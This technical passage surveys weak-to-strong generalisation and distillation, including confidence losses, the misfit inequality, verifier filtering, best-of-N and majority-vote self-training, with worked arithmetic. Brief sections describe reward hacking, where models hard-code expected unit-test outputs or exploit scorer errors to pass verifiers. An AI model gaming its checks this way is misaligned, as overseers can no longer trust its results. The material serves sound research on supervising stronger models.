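| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The second student's PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. This student is more accurate than the first but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher. A student can therefore have a high PGR without being good, since PGR measures how much of the student's ability the weak labels elicited.

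### Language, chess and human preferences

The main experiments covered 22 language tasks with two possible answers, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move, and reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence |
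| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the chat text, without the preference labels |

The students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of sizes, but this doesn't always mean the teacher's labels were useful. In chess, some students of much weaker teachers did worse than the same base model without fine-tuning. In many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on true labels, so they must already have had most of the ability they needed.

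The intermediate models formed a distillation chain in which each student was larger than the last. In chess, a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, through two intermediate sizes up to the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. The method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where wide gaps between teacher and student had not lowered the PGR.

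### Rewarding the student's confidence

Burns and colleagues also found that students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should make the student a perfect copy of its teacher, giving a PGR of zero. Even with the limited data used in the experiments, large students of weak teachers often got better at first and then worse. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment requires true labels.

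To reduce the copying, they added the student's own answer to the training target:

target = (1 − w) × teacher's probability + w × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 if its probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. For the largest students, the weight w on this answer rises from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 40% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student towards 40%. With w at 0.75 and the student's answer counted as 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, which is close to the student's original 90%.

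With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this auxiliary confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *weak to strong generalization*, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and it would reinforce a confident mistake as strongly as a confident correct answer. The method also used the fact that both answers were equally common among the true labels. The researchers set the threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as 1. They report that this balancing made little difference in most cases but helped a lot in a few.

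### Which mistakes students copy

How much a student gains depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers. When the student could represent the teacher exactly, it improved very little on the teacher. It became much more accurate than its labels when they replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, as expected, since random errors tend to average out.

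In a more extreme test, they added the teacher's answer to every prompt, so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR on language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The good results in the main experiments therefore depended on the teacher's mistakes being hard to copy. Larger students copied fewer of them, but Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

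*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies the same question with open models. It pairs four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the language tasks, following a 2024 reproduction by Scherlis and colleagues. The paper considers complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% when trained by a teacher with 70%. If the two models' mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88% of the questions, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. If the student knows only answers that the teacher also knows, that figure is 70%, and no way of choosing between their answers could beat the teacher.

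### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for tasks with numerical answers, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's can measure how much the student improves on the teacher. They call this difference the misfit.

For each input, let y be the true value, t the teacher's prediction and s the student's. E stands for the average over all inputs. The theorem makes three assumptions:

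1. Of all the predictors the student could become, called its class, s is the closest to t.
2. The class is convex, which means that any weighted average of two predictors in the class is also in the class.
3. The class contains the truth, y.

The teacher's error splits into three parts:

E(t − y)² = E(s − y)² + E(s − t)² + 2M, where M = E[(s − t)(y − s)]

The first part is the student's error and the second is the misfit. To see that M can't be negative, move the student a small fraction ε of the way towards the truth. The new predictor, s + ε(y − s), is in the class because the class is convex and contains y. Its average squared distance from the teacher is

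E(s − t)² + 2εM + ε²E(y − s)²

This can't be less than E(s − t)², because s was already the closest predictor to the teacher. So 2M + εE(y − s)² is at least zero however small ε is, which is possible only if M is at least zero. Leaving out M gives

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The student's class is often linear, for instance when a developer trains only the last layer of a network. M is then zero, and the inequality becomes an equality. In the example, the student cannot represent 0.10 of the teacher's error, so it copies only the other 0.15. A student that could represent the teacher exactly would have a misfit of zero and copy all of the teacher's error, consistent with the ceiling argument.

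### How the assumptions hold up

The class of functions a real student can learn rarely contains the exact truth, and training rarely finds the exact closest predictor. Charikar and colleagues prove a second version of the bound for this case, with two added error terms. The first grows with the square root of the lowest error the student could reach. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example. The second comes from the limited number of training examples and shrinks as the fourth root of that number grows, so halving this term takes 16 times as many training examples.

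These additions matter in practice. Charikar and colleagues trained a large chemistry model separately on labels from each of eight smaller ones, to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. In all eight cases, the student's error was higher than the simple bound, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit. The best student's error was 1.07, while its bound was 0.90. On a second dataset, half of the bounds were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The bounds still helped in choosing a teacher, since the lowest one identified the best student on two of three datasets.

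The convexity assumption fails when a developer fine-tunes a whole network, but in small simulations with three kinds of non-convex class, the gain still closely matched the misfit. The assumption about the truth is more important. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better model taught the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. The same reversal happened without a swap when there was little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. A large misfit therefore indicates a gain only if the student has better features than the teacher, and a larger student doesn't always have them.

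Disagreeing with the teacher is also safer under squared error than in classification. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and its student disagrees with it on 10%. The student's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on which answers it changed. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) have since related misfit to gain for losses other than squared error.

### When mistakes are expensive to copy

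In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that a student classifier can improve on its teacher if it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Their example is a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing more. A student built on SentenceBERT, a model that represents sentences by their meaning, tends to treat reviews with similar meanings alike. It corrected some of the teacher's labels and also did reasonably well on reviews with neither word.

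The formal condition, called expansion, requires any large enough group of mislabelled examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours. If the group makes up a certain share of the mislabelled examples, its neighbours must make up more than c times that share of the correctly labelled ones. Suppose one class has 100 mislabelled examples and 900 correct ones, and c is 0.8. Any 50 of the mislabelled examples must then have more than 360 correctly labelled neighbours between them. To copy those 50 mistakes, a student that gives neighbours the same label would also have to get more than 360 correctly labelled examples wrong, which would greatly increase its training loss.

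The student only has to label most neighbours alike, but the theory assumes that the teacher is right on more than half of the examples it labels in each class. Lang and colleagues show that developers can in principle check expansion from a finite dataset, and they found evidence of it in real data in limited experiments.

### Better regularisation and better features

A student can also be better than its teacher at ignoring noise. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first study linear regression with the kind of penalty on large parameters described earlier. If the teacher's penalty was too light, a student with a suitable penalty can correct for this and outperform the teacher. If the teacher's penalty was already optimal or too heavy, the student cannot outperform it. Das and Sanghavi, by contrast, proved that self-distillation can sometimes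 beat the best possible penalty. The results probably differ because Moniri and Hassani's inputs vary equally in all directions, so the student has no weak directions to suppress.

Moniri and Hassani describe two other mechanisms that work even when the teacher is trained as well as it can be. In one, the student's penalty varies by parameter and suits the task better than the teacher's, perhaps because of the student's architecture or pretraining. In the other, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part, and the student learns that part from the teacher while keeping its knowledge of the hard part from pretraining. The second mechanism seems closest to what Burns and colleagues hoped for, although the proof covers only a simple network after one training step on its first layer.

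### Students that fit every wrong label

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) show that a student can reproduce every wrong label in its training set and still do well on new examples. In the setting they analyze, the teacher is barely better than random guessing, and the student could represent the teacher exactly. But the feature that determines the true answer stands out more in the student's data than in the teacher's. With enough weak labels, the effect of that feature adds up, while the effects of the mistakes spread thinly over a huge number of other features.

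The student's accuracy depends on the ratio r between the true signal it has learned and everything else:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(r) / π

The student's accuracy is 53% when the ratio r is 0.1, 75% when r is 1 and 97% when r is 10. As the amount of data and the number of features grow together, r tends to zero if there are too few weak labels and to infinity if there are enough, so the student ends up either guessing at random or almost perfectly accurate. In Wu and Sahai's simulations, accuracy rises gradually instead of jumping, because real datasets are finite. Wu and Sahai also expect the student to start imitating the teacher if weak labels greatly outnumber the features.

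In this model, a student can't improve on random guessing by training on its own labels, because a teacher with the same features adds nothing. Wu and Sahai also note a disagreement with *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which attributes success to drawing out knowledge the student already has. By their account, that paper claims that plain fine-tuning on weak labels tends not to work, whereas their theorem gives conditions under which it does.

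In linear regression, a student can do better when trained on a weaker teacher's labels than on true ones. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) studies students with fewer examples than features. The ideal teacher gives the most important features more than their true weight and the rest less. Even a teacher that omits the less important features can produce a better student than the same number of true labels would, because the student has too little data to estimate those features well.

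This advantage doesn't improve the scaling law, however. Suppose the student's error is 1/√n after n true labels and 0.8/√n after n labels from the ideal teacher. Using the teacher is then equivalent to having about 56% more true labels at every n, but the error still falls at the same rate. The comparison is between two students, so it doesn't show that either one beats its teacher. Designing the ideal teacher also requires knowing the true answer in advance.

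### Shared mistakes and missing skills

In each of these accounts, something besides the teacher's labels favours the right answer: a class that contains the truth, correctly labelled neighbours, a better penalty or clearer features. None of these helps if the student makes the same mistakes as its teacher. A student that shares the leap-year mistake from the earlier example would fit the wrong label for 1900 perfectly, and the confidence loss would only strengthen the error. Neighbouring examples such as 1800 and 1700 wouldn't correct it, because their labels are wrong too.

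The theories also don't cover skills that the student lacks entirely. If nothing in its pretraining bears on the task, the true function is far outside the class it can learn, and the extra error terms in Charikar and colleagues' bound can exceed any gain. The language tasks in the 2023 experiments were far from this extreme. Burns and colleagues think that GPT-4's pretraining text very probably included science questions like those in one of the tests, which may have made their results too optimistic. Their image experiment avoided this problem because the students' networks had never seen a classification label. Those networks still had useful visual features, though. A student without relevant features would have had only AlexNet's labels to learn from.

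## Keeping only the teacher's correct outputs

A developer can check a teacher's answers with a verifier and train the student only on the ones that pass. The verifier adds information about which answers are right, which the teacher's outputs don't contain. The student can then learn to solve problems on its first attempt that the teacher solves only sometimes.

### What a verifier adds

The earlier teacher answers question B correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A student trained to copy all its answers and run at low temperature would always give that wrong answer. If a perfect verifier removes the wrong answers first, the student trains only on correct ones and learns to answer correctly every time.

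Filtering raises the student's ceiling from the teacher's average accuracy to the share of questions the teacher solves at least once. Suppose a teacher solves a third of the questions 90% of the time, another third 10% of the time, and the rest never. With one attempt per question, it scores 33%. With 30 attempts per question and a perfect verifier, the developer gets a correct answer to nearly every question in the first group and 96% of those in the second, or about 65% overall. How much of this gain carries over to new questions depends on how well the student generalises.

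Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose one passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers to a question that the teacher solves 30% of the time, 300 are right and 700 wrong. The verifier passes 285 of the right ones and 35 of the wrong ones, so 89% of the training data is correct. If the teacher solves the question only 1% of the time, about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones pass, and only 16% of the data is correct. In general, for a teacher with accuracy a,

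share correct = a × s / [a × s + (1 − a) × f]

where s is the share of right answers that pass and f is the share of wrong answers that pass.

| Teacher's accuracy | Correct after filtering, f = 5% | Correct after filtering, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 5% | 50% | 98% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |

On hard questions, it is therefore much more important for the verifier to reject wrong answers than to accept every right one. A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. An independent check of the same quality would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 16% to 78%, but running the same unit test twice would not change it.

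Data that is 16% correct may still be useful, because a student can average out the wrong answers if they are all different. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error, it may accept the same wrong answer repeatedly, and the student will learn it.

### Early filtered distillation

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2022), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues had GPT-3 write millions of commonsense statements about the causes and effects of everyday events. They trained a critic on about 10,000 human judgements to verify the statements and discarded those it rated poorly. The student trained on the rest was about 100 times smaller than GPT-3, but human raters accepted 87.5% of its statements, compared with 73.3% of GPT-3's. A student trained without the critic reached 78.4%, so the critic accounts for about 9 points of the 14-point improvement over GPT-3.

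Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) made a model its own teacher in *STaR*. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning for each training question. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to the known answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process. The model reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, compared with 36.6% when given only a few worked examples and 60.0% when fine-tuned on the answers without reasoning.

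Later work called this kind of procedure rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues (2023) used it with correct solutions pooled from several models, raising a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 35.9% to 49.3%. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST-EM, which alternates between sampling and fine-tuning for several rounds. The method worked well for mathematics, but on programming problems a second round made the model worse.

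The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) makes the best-known claim that a student surpassed its teacher. Microsoft trained phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, largely on synthetic text, much of it from GPT-4o. Phi-4 scored 56.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, and 80.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 74.6%. But it scored 3.0% on short factual questions, where GPT-4o scored 39.4%. The developers filtered some of the data by running code and comparing repeated answers, but they also trained phi-4 on web pages and other human text. The report doesn't separate the effect of filtering from that of everything else, so phi-4's higher scores aren't good evidence for filtering in particular.

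### Filtering tested by itself

*A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It studied four mixture-of-experts models, which divide each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Each model answered training questions in mathematics, programming and science. The verifier compared the final answer with the known one or ran unit tests, and the model then trained on its own answers that passed. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests. The last column shows scores for reinforcement learning with the same verifier and training time.

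| Model | Before training | Own correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 13.6% | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 32.5% | 34.3% | 34.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.6% | 50.7% | 53.3% |

All four models also improved in programming and science. If the model before training counts as the teacher, the student surpassed it in every case. The comparison was fair, since both were tested with ten samples per question at temperature 1 and the same length limit and reasoning mode. A lower temperature might have given the teacher part of the gain because, like filtering, it reduces random mistakes.

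Chen and colleagues then built a stronger teacher from each model by letting it use more experts per token, in most cases all of them. This damaged the model, so they repaired it by on-policy distillation from the original and then improved it by reinforcement learning with the verifier. Finally, they tried three ways of distilling this teacher back into the original model, which still used only a few experts. The table again shows mathematics scores.

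| Model | Teacher | Student of the teacher's correct answers | Student by plain on-policy distillation | Student by extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17.3% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.3% | 34.4% | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.2% | 55.9% | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.7% | 56.5% | 57.5% | 59.8% |

Students trained only on the teacher's correct answers scored below the teacher on all four models, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. They also trailed in programming, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. This is probably because reinforcement learning had already used the verifier to improve the teacher's usual answers, which left less for filtering to improve. The student also had fewer active experts.

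Extrapolation did better because it gives the student a target beyond the teacher, 1.25 times as far from the original model in the same direction. For example, if the original model gives one of two possible next tokens a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 60%, the student's target is about 65%. The student can surpass the teacher if training moved the teacher in a good direction but not far enough.

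Students trained this way outscored their teachers in mathematics by 0.1 to 2.1 points. In programming, three of them scored 1.0 to 1.7 points higher than their teachers and the fourth scored 0.4 lower. The verifier was not used in this last step, though it had shaped the direction in which the teacher changed. These results show that a student can surpass a teacher already trained with a verifier, but filtering the teacher's answers was not enough to achieve this.

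### Outcome rewards in on-policy distillation

The teacher's token-by-token scores in on-policy distillation can be a poor guide to whether the student's answer is right. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) took one right and one wrong response by Qwen3-1.7B to each of 500 mathematics questions. Scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher discouraged the final answer in 20.4% of the right responses and encouraged it in 40.8% of the wrong ones. Scores from a 235-billion-parameter teacher discouraged almost every final answer, including 97.8% of the right ones, probably because the student's text was so unlike the teacher's own.

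A verifier can help decide how strongly the student should follow each of the teacher's corrections. In *Dr. OPD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the student write eight responses to each problem and checked them against the known answer or with unit tests. They used the results to estimate which change to the student would raise its success rate fastest. They then gave corrections that pointed in the same direction as this change a weight above 1, up to 3, and corrections that opposed it a weight below 1, down to 0.001.

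They used this method to train Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, on mathematics problems in one run and programming problems in another.

| | Mathematics (5 tests) | Programming (3 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 22.6% | 41.4% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 25.3% | 43.4% |
| Distillation with weights | 35.0% | 48.4% |
| Teacher | 34.1% | 52.7% |

The student outscored its teacher by 0.9 points in mathematics but did not surpass it in programming. The lead in mathematics is fragile. The student was ahead on three of the five tests. Wang and colleagues saved it every 10 training steps and reported the version that scored best on those same tests, an advantage the teacher did not have. They also tried five settings for the strength of the weights, and the student beat the teacher at only one.

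The students led by more when they were the same size as their teachers, which were versions of Qwen3-4B and its base model that had already been through reinforcement learning. One student scored 57.8% against its teacher's 55.2%, and the other scored 36.0% against 34.1%. In the first pair, however, plain on-policy distillation had already reached 55.6%, so the student slightly outperformed its teacher even without the verifier.

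Wang and colleagues also prove that, whatever the weights, the student minimises its loss only by matching the teacher exactly. The weights change the course of training, but a student with enough capacity and training would still become a copy of its teacher. The student therefore stays ahead of its teacher only if training stops before that point, and in these experiments it stopped after 50 steps.

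A student can surpass its teacher without a verifier. Fang and colleagues used no outcome reward to train the 8-billion-parameter student that beat its larger teacher on average. In their other four teacher–student pairs, the teacher's average was 3.3 to 20.7 points higher.

### How much came from the teacher or the verifier?

Wang and colleagues made a fair comparison between Qwen3-1.7B and its teacher by turning off thinking mode for both. But as with Fang and colleagues' result, training may have transferred some of the student's thinking-mode ability to its direct answers. Ding and Zhang report that before any further training, Qwen3-1.7B gets 13.4% on AIME 2024 with thinking off and 46.6% with it on. After training, Wang and colleagues' student reached only 25.6% with thinking off.

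Ding and Zhang's other experiments support this suspicion. They removed the teacher and penalised the 20% of tokens in each response that the student had given the lowest probability. A fixed penalty worked about as well as on-policy distillation. When they made the penalty larger where the student was less certain, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 13.4% to 48.9% on AIME 2024 with thinking off, and its answers became longer. Qwen3-4B, the teacher in Wang and colleagues' experiment, scores 23.3% in the same mode, so the smaller model can beat it by more than 25 points without a teacher or a verifier.

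Verifiers can still be useful. With a verifier but no teacher, reinforcement learning raised the same model to 34.0%, and Chen and colleagues found gains on models from three other families. But a narrow lead over a Qwen3 teacher with thinking off is weak evidence that the student gained any new ability from the teacher or the verifier.

### Giving the teacher the same verifier

A student trained with a verifier has had help that its teacher may have lacked. The teacher could also be trained with that verifier, or it could use the verifier when answering a question by making several attempts and keeping one that passes.

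Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the teacher could gain from training. On the five mathematics tests, the teacher, Qwen3-4B, scored 34.1% and the smaller student scored 35.0%. A version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning scored 55.2%. That training used different data and may have taken much longer, but the trained version's 20-point lead over the student is far larger than the student's 0.9-point lead over Qwen3-4B.

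Using the verifier at answer time can help the teacher just as much. Raters accepted 87.5% of the statements from West and colleagues' student, but 96.4% of the GPT-3 statements that passed the critic's strictest setting. The two tasks weren't equally hard, because the student had to respond to new prompts while the critic could discard more than half of GPT-3's statements. Similarly, with thinking off, Qwen3-1.7B solves 13.4% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt and 40.0% at least once in 32 attempts, so with 32 attempts and a perfect verifier it would score 40.0%. After reinforcement learning, it solves 34.0% on a single attempt, which is still lower.

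When both versions get 32 attempts and the verifier, the trained one solves 70.0% of the problems and the untrained one solves 40.0%. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than help the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, at least with thinking off. With thinking on, the untrained model solves 80.0% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts.

A verifier is often available only during training, because known answers exist for training problems but not for a user's new question. A student that has learned from outputs the verifier accepted can therefore be more useful than its teacher, even if the teacher would outperform it with access to the verifier. Programming and formal proof are exceptions, because software can often run the tests or check the proof when the model answers.

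### What filtering misses

Filtering can't produce a right answer that the teacher never gives, as in the leap-year example, and it often misses rare ones. If the teacher solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 16 attempts will yield a correct answer only 15% of the time. The method in *STaR* partly avoids this by showing the model the correct answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. This supplies training data for problems the model failed, but the model may invent reasoning that reaches the correct answer without justifying it.

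Correct answers can come with bad reasoning even without such hints. Suppose a teacher knows the answers to 20% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 40% right, so half of the answers that pass the filter are lucky guesses. The science questions that Chen and colleagues used for training and testing were multiple-choice, so some of their filtered data probably had this problem. Lucky guesses are rarer when the answer is a number or a program, but *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found invalid working behind many correct numerical answers. A verifier that checks each step can reject such working, although it is harder to build than one that checks only the final answer.

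Filtering also tends to remove hard questions from the data. Suppose the teacher solves half of the questions 30% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. With a perfect verifier and the same number of attempts at each question, only about 3% of the correct answers come from the harder half. ReST-EM reduces this imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per question, but a question the teacher never solves still contributes nothing.

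Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with a weaker student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Their method gains nothing from the verifier when the eight responses to a problem are all right or all wrong, so they gave this student easier problems. Even so, the weights improved its mathematics score by only 1.8 points over plain on-policy distillation, compared with 9.7 points for the stronger student. They attribute the difference to the small number of correct responses.

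Finally, a model can learn to satisfy the verifier without solving the problem. If a unit test tries only three inputs, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass. Once such programs enter the training data, the student writes more of them, and in the next round still more pass. Trained graders and majority votes can have the same problem. Ding and Zhang tested a method that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 13.4% to 19.9%, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 40% to 30%, or from 12 of the 30 problems to 9. The vote probably reinforced some common wrong answers and made rare correct ones less likely.

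### Where distillation becomes reinforcement learning

When a model trains on its own correct answers, filtered distillation and reinforcement learning can be the same calculation. The simplest form of reinforcement learning samples an answer, gives it a reward, and raises the logarithm of its probability in proportion to the reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, only right answers affect training, each with full weight, just as in fine-tuning on the answers that pass.

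As training continues, filtered fine-tuning usually makes many updates on a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the latest version of the model. Many reinforcement learning methods also learn from failures. The version that Wang and colleagues use to measure success takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for its group, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right one counts for about +1.62 and each wrong one for about −0.54. A right answer counts for more when it is rare, so this method gives hard questions more weight than plain filtering does, as long as at least one answer is right. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning beat filtered fine-tuning in 11 of Chen and colleagues' 12 comparisons, though most of the margins were below one point.

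The boundary also blurs when the teacher's probabilities replace the reward. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) studies a model that learns from a copy of itself that has also seen a verified answer or solution. The paper shows that, for a given piece of the student's text, the distillation update can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning update.

A practical way to separate distillation from reinforcement learning is to check which model wrote the answers. West and colleagues' student learned from GPT-3's text, so this was distillation. STaR and ReST-EM are closer to reinforcement learning, because after the first round each model learns from answers found by an improved version of itself. The original teacher's success rate then no longer limits the training data. If the first version solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the third may solve it once in ten, and the problem can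 then enter the training data.

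## Training a student on the results of longer computation

A model usually answers better when it uses more inference compute, either by writing out long reasoning or by choosing among many attempts. A developer can run this computation once, during training, and teach a student to give the improved answers directly. The teacher is the model with the extra computation, and the student is often the same model without it. A successful student surpasses the original model when each gets one attempt, but rarely when the original model uses all the extra computation.

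### The best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring. The scorer is often a reward model. Let q be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than answer y. If there are no ties and each answer is so improbable that the same one hardly ever comes up twice, then

best-of-N probability of y = N × q^(N−1) × original probability of y

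With N = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as probable, while a median answer (q = 0.5) becomes about 1/2,000 as probable. The returned answer comes from the top tenth of the model's answers 81% of the time.

The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of that multiplier, taken over the answers that best-of-N returns. For those answers, q behaves like the highest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, whose logarithm averages −1/N. The divergence is therefore

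log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so a returned answer is typically about six times as probable under best-of-16 as under the original model. Over an answer of 200 tokens, that averages less than 0.01 nats per token, so the student's probabilities need to change very little.

Many papers treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and one of them is right. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the right answer, however large N is, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is close for a paragraph of text, where any particular wording is very improbable, but far too high for a yes-or-no question.

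Beirami and colleagues also prove that a best-of-N answer outscores a single fresh answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time.

| N | Divergence, at most | Win rate against one sample, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 256 | 4.55 nats | 99.6% |

The gains diminish quickly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that the reward can rise no faster than the square root of the divergence. Going from 16 samples to 256 takes 16 times as much computation but raises that limit by about 57%.

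### Distilling the selection

Some products can't use best-of-N directly, because it has to finish every candidate before choosing one. The voice assistant in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) has to start speaking before its answer is complete, so its developers trained the model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring candidates instead. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also trains on the best and worst of n samples, so that the model learns from the losing answers too.

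Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train the student to match the whole best-of-N distribution. Their loss combines the two directions of the KL divergence:

loss = (1 − β) × KL(best-of-N ‖ student) + β × KL(student ‖ best-of-N)

The first term amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers, which on its own can spread the student's probability too widely. The second term penalises answers that best-of-N would rarely return, but on its own it can concentrate the student's probability too narrowly. Computing the second term requires an estimate of q, which comes from comparing the student's answer with samples from the original model. In a test on summarising news articles with N = 8, setting β to 0.5 reduced both divergences, while setting it to 0 or 1 mainly reduced one.

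*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a single round can only make the student as good as best-of-N of the starting model. Sessa and colleagues get further by repeating the process. The best of two answers, each already the best of two, is the best of four, so four perfect rounds with N = 2 would give the student best-of-16 quality. In their experiments, repeated rounds with N = 2 or 4 kept raising the reward, while students trained towards a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, and stopped sooner when N was smaller. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the repeated method also reached a higher reward at a given divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four settings.

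These gains are in the score that the training optimises, so they are weak evidence that the answers got better. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) notes that if a reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, best-of-N does no better than a single sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger N can lower answer quality by finding answers that exploit the scorer's errors. As with weak unit tests, a student trained on those answers would learn to produce more of them.

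### Majority votes as training labels

A majority vote needs no scorer. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write 32 solutions to each training question. They used the most common final answer as a pseudo-label and fine-tuned the model on the solutions that reached it. No one told the model which answers were correct. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics nevertheless improved:

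| | One solution | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| After training | 73.5% | 82.1% |

The student nearly matched its teacher's vote while generating only one solution. Lowering the teacher's temperature wouldn't have done the same, because a model can reach the same answer through different lines of reasoning. Suppose six lines, each with a probability of 10%, lead to the right answer, and one line with a probability of 40% leads to a wrong answer. At a temperature near zero, the model will probably follow the 40% line and get the question wrong. A vote over many solutions favours the right answer by about 60 to 40.

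Repeating the vote can't correct a model that leans the wrong way. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the right one 60% of the time, and its samples are independent. The chance that at least three of five samples are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

A student that learns to give the vote's answer is right 68% of the time, and a vote over five of the student's answers is right 81% of the time. But the same procedure lowers accuracy on a question that the model initially answers correctly 40% of the time.

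| Rounds of voting and distillation | Starts at 60% | Starts at 40% | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

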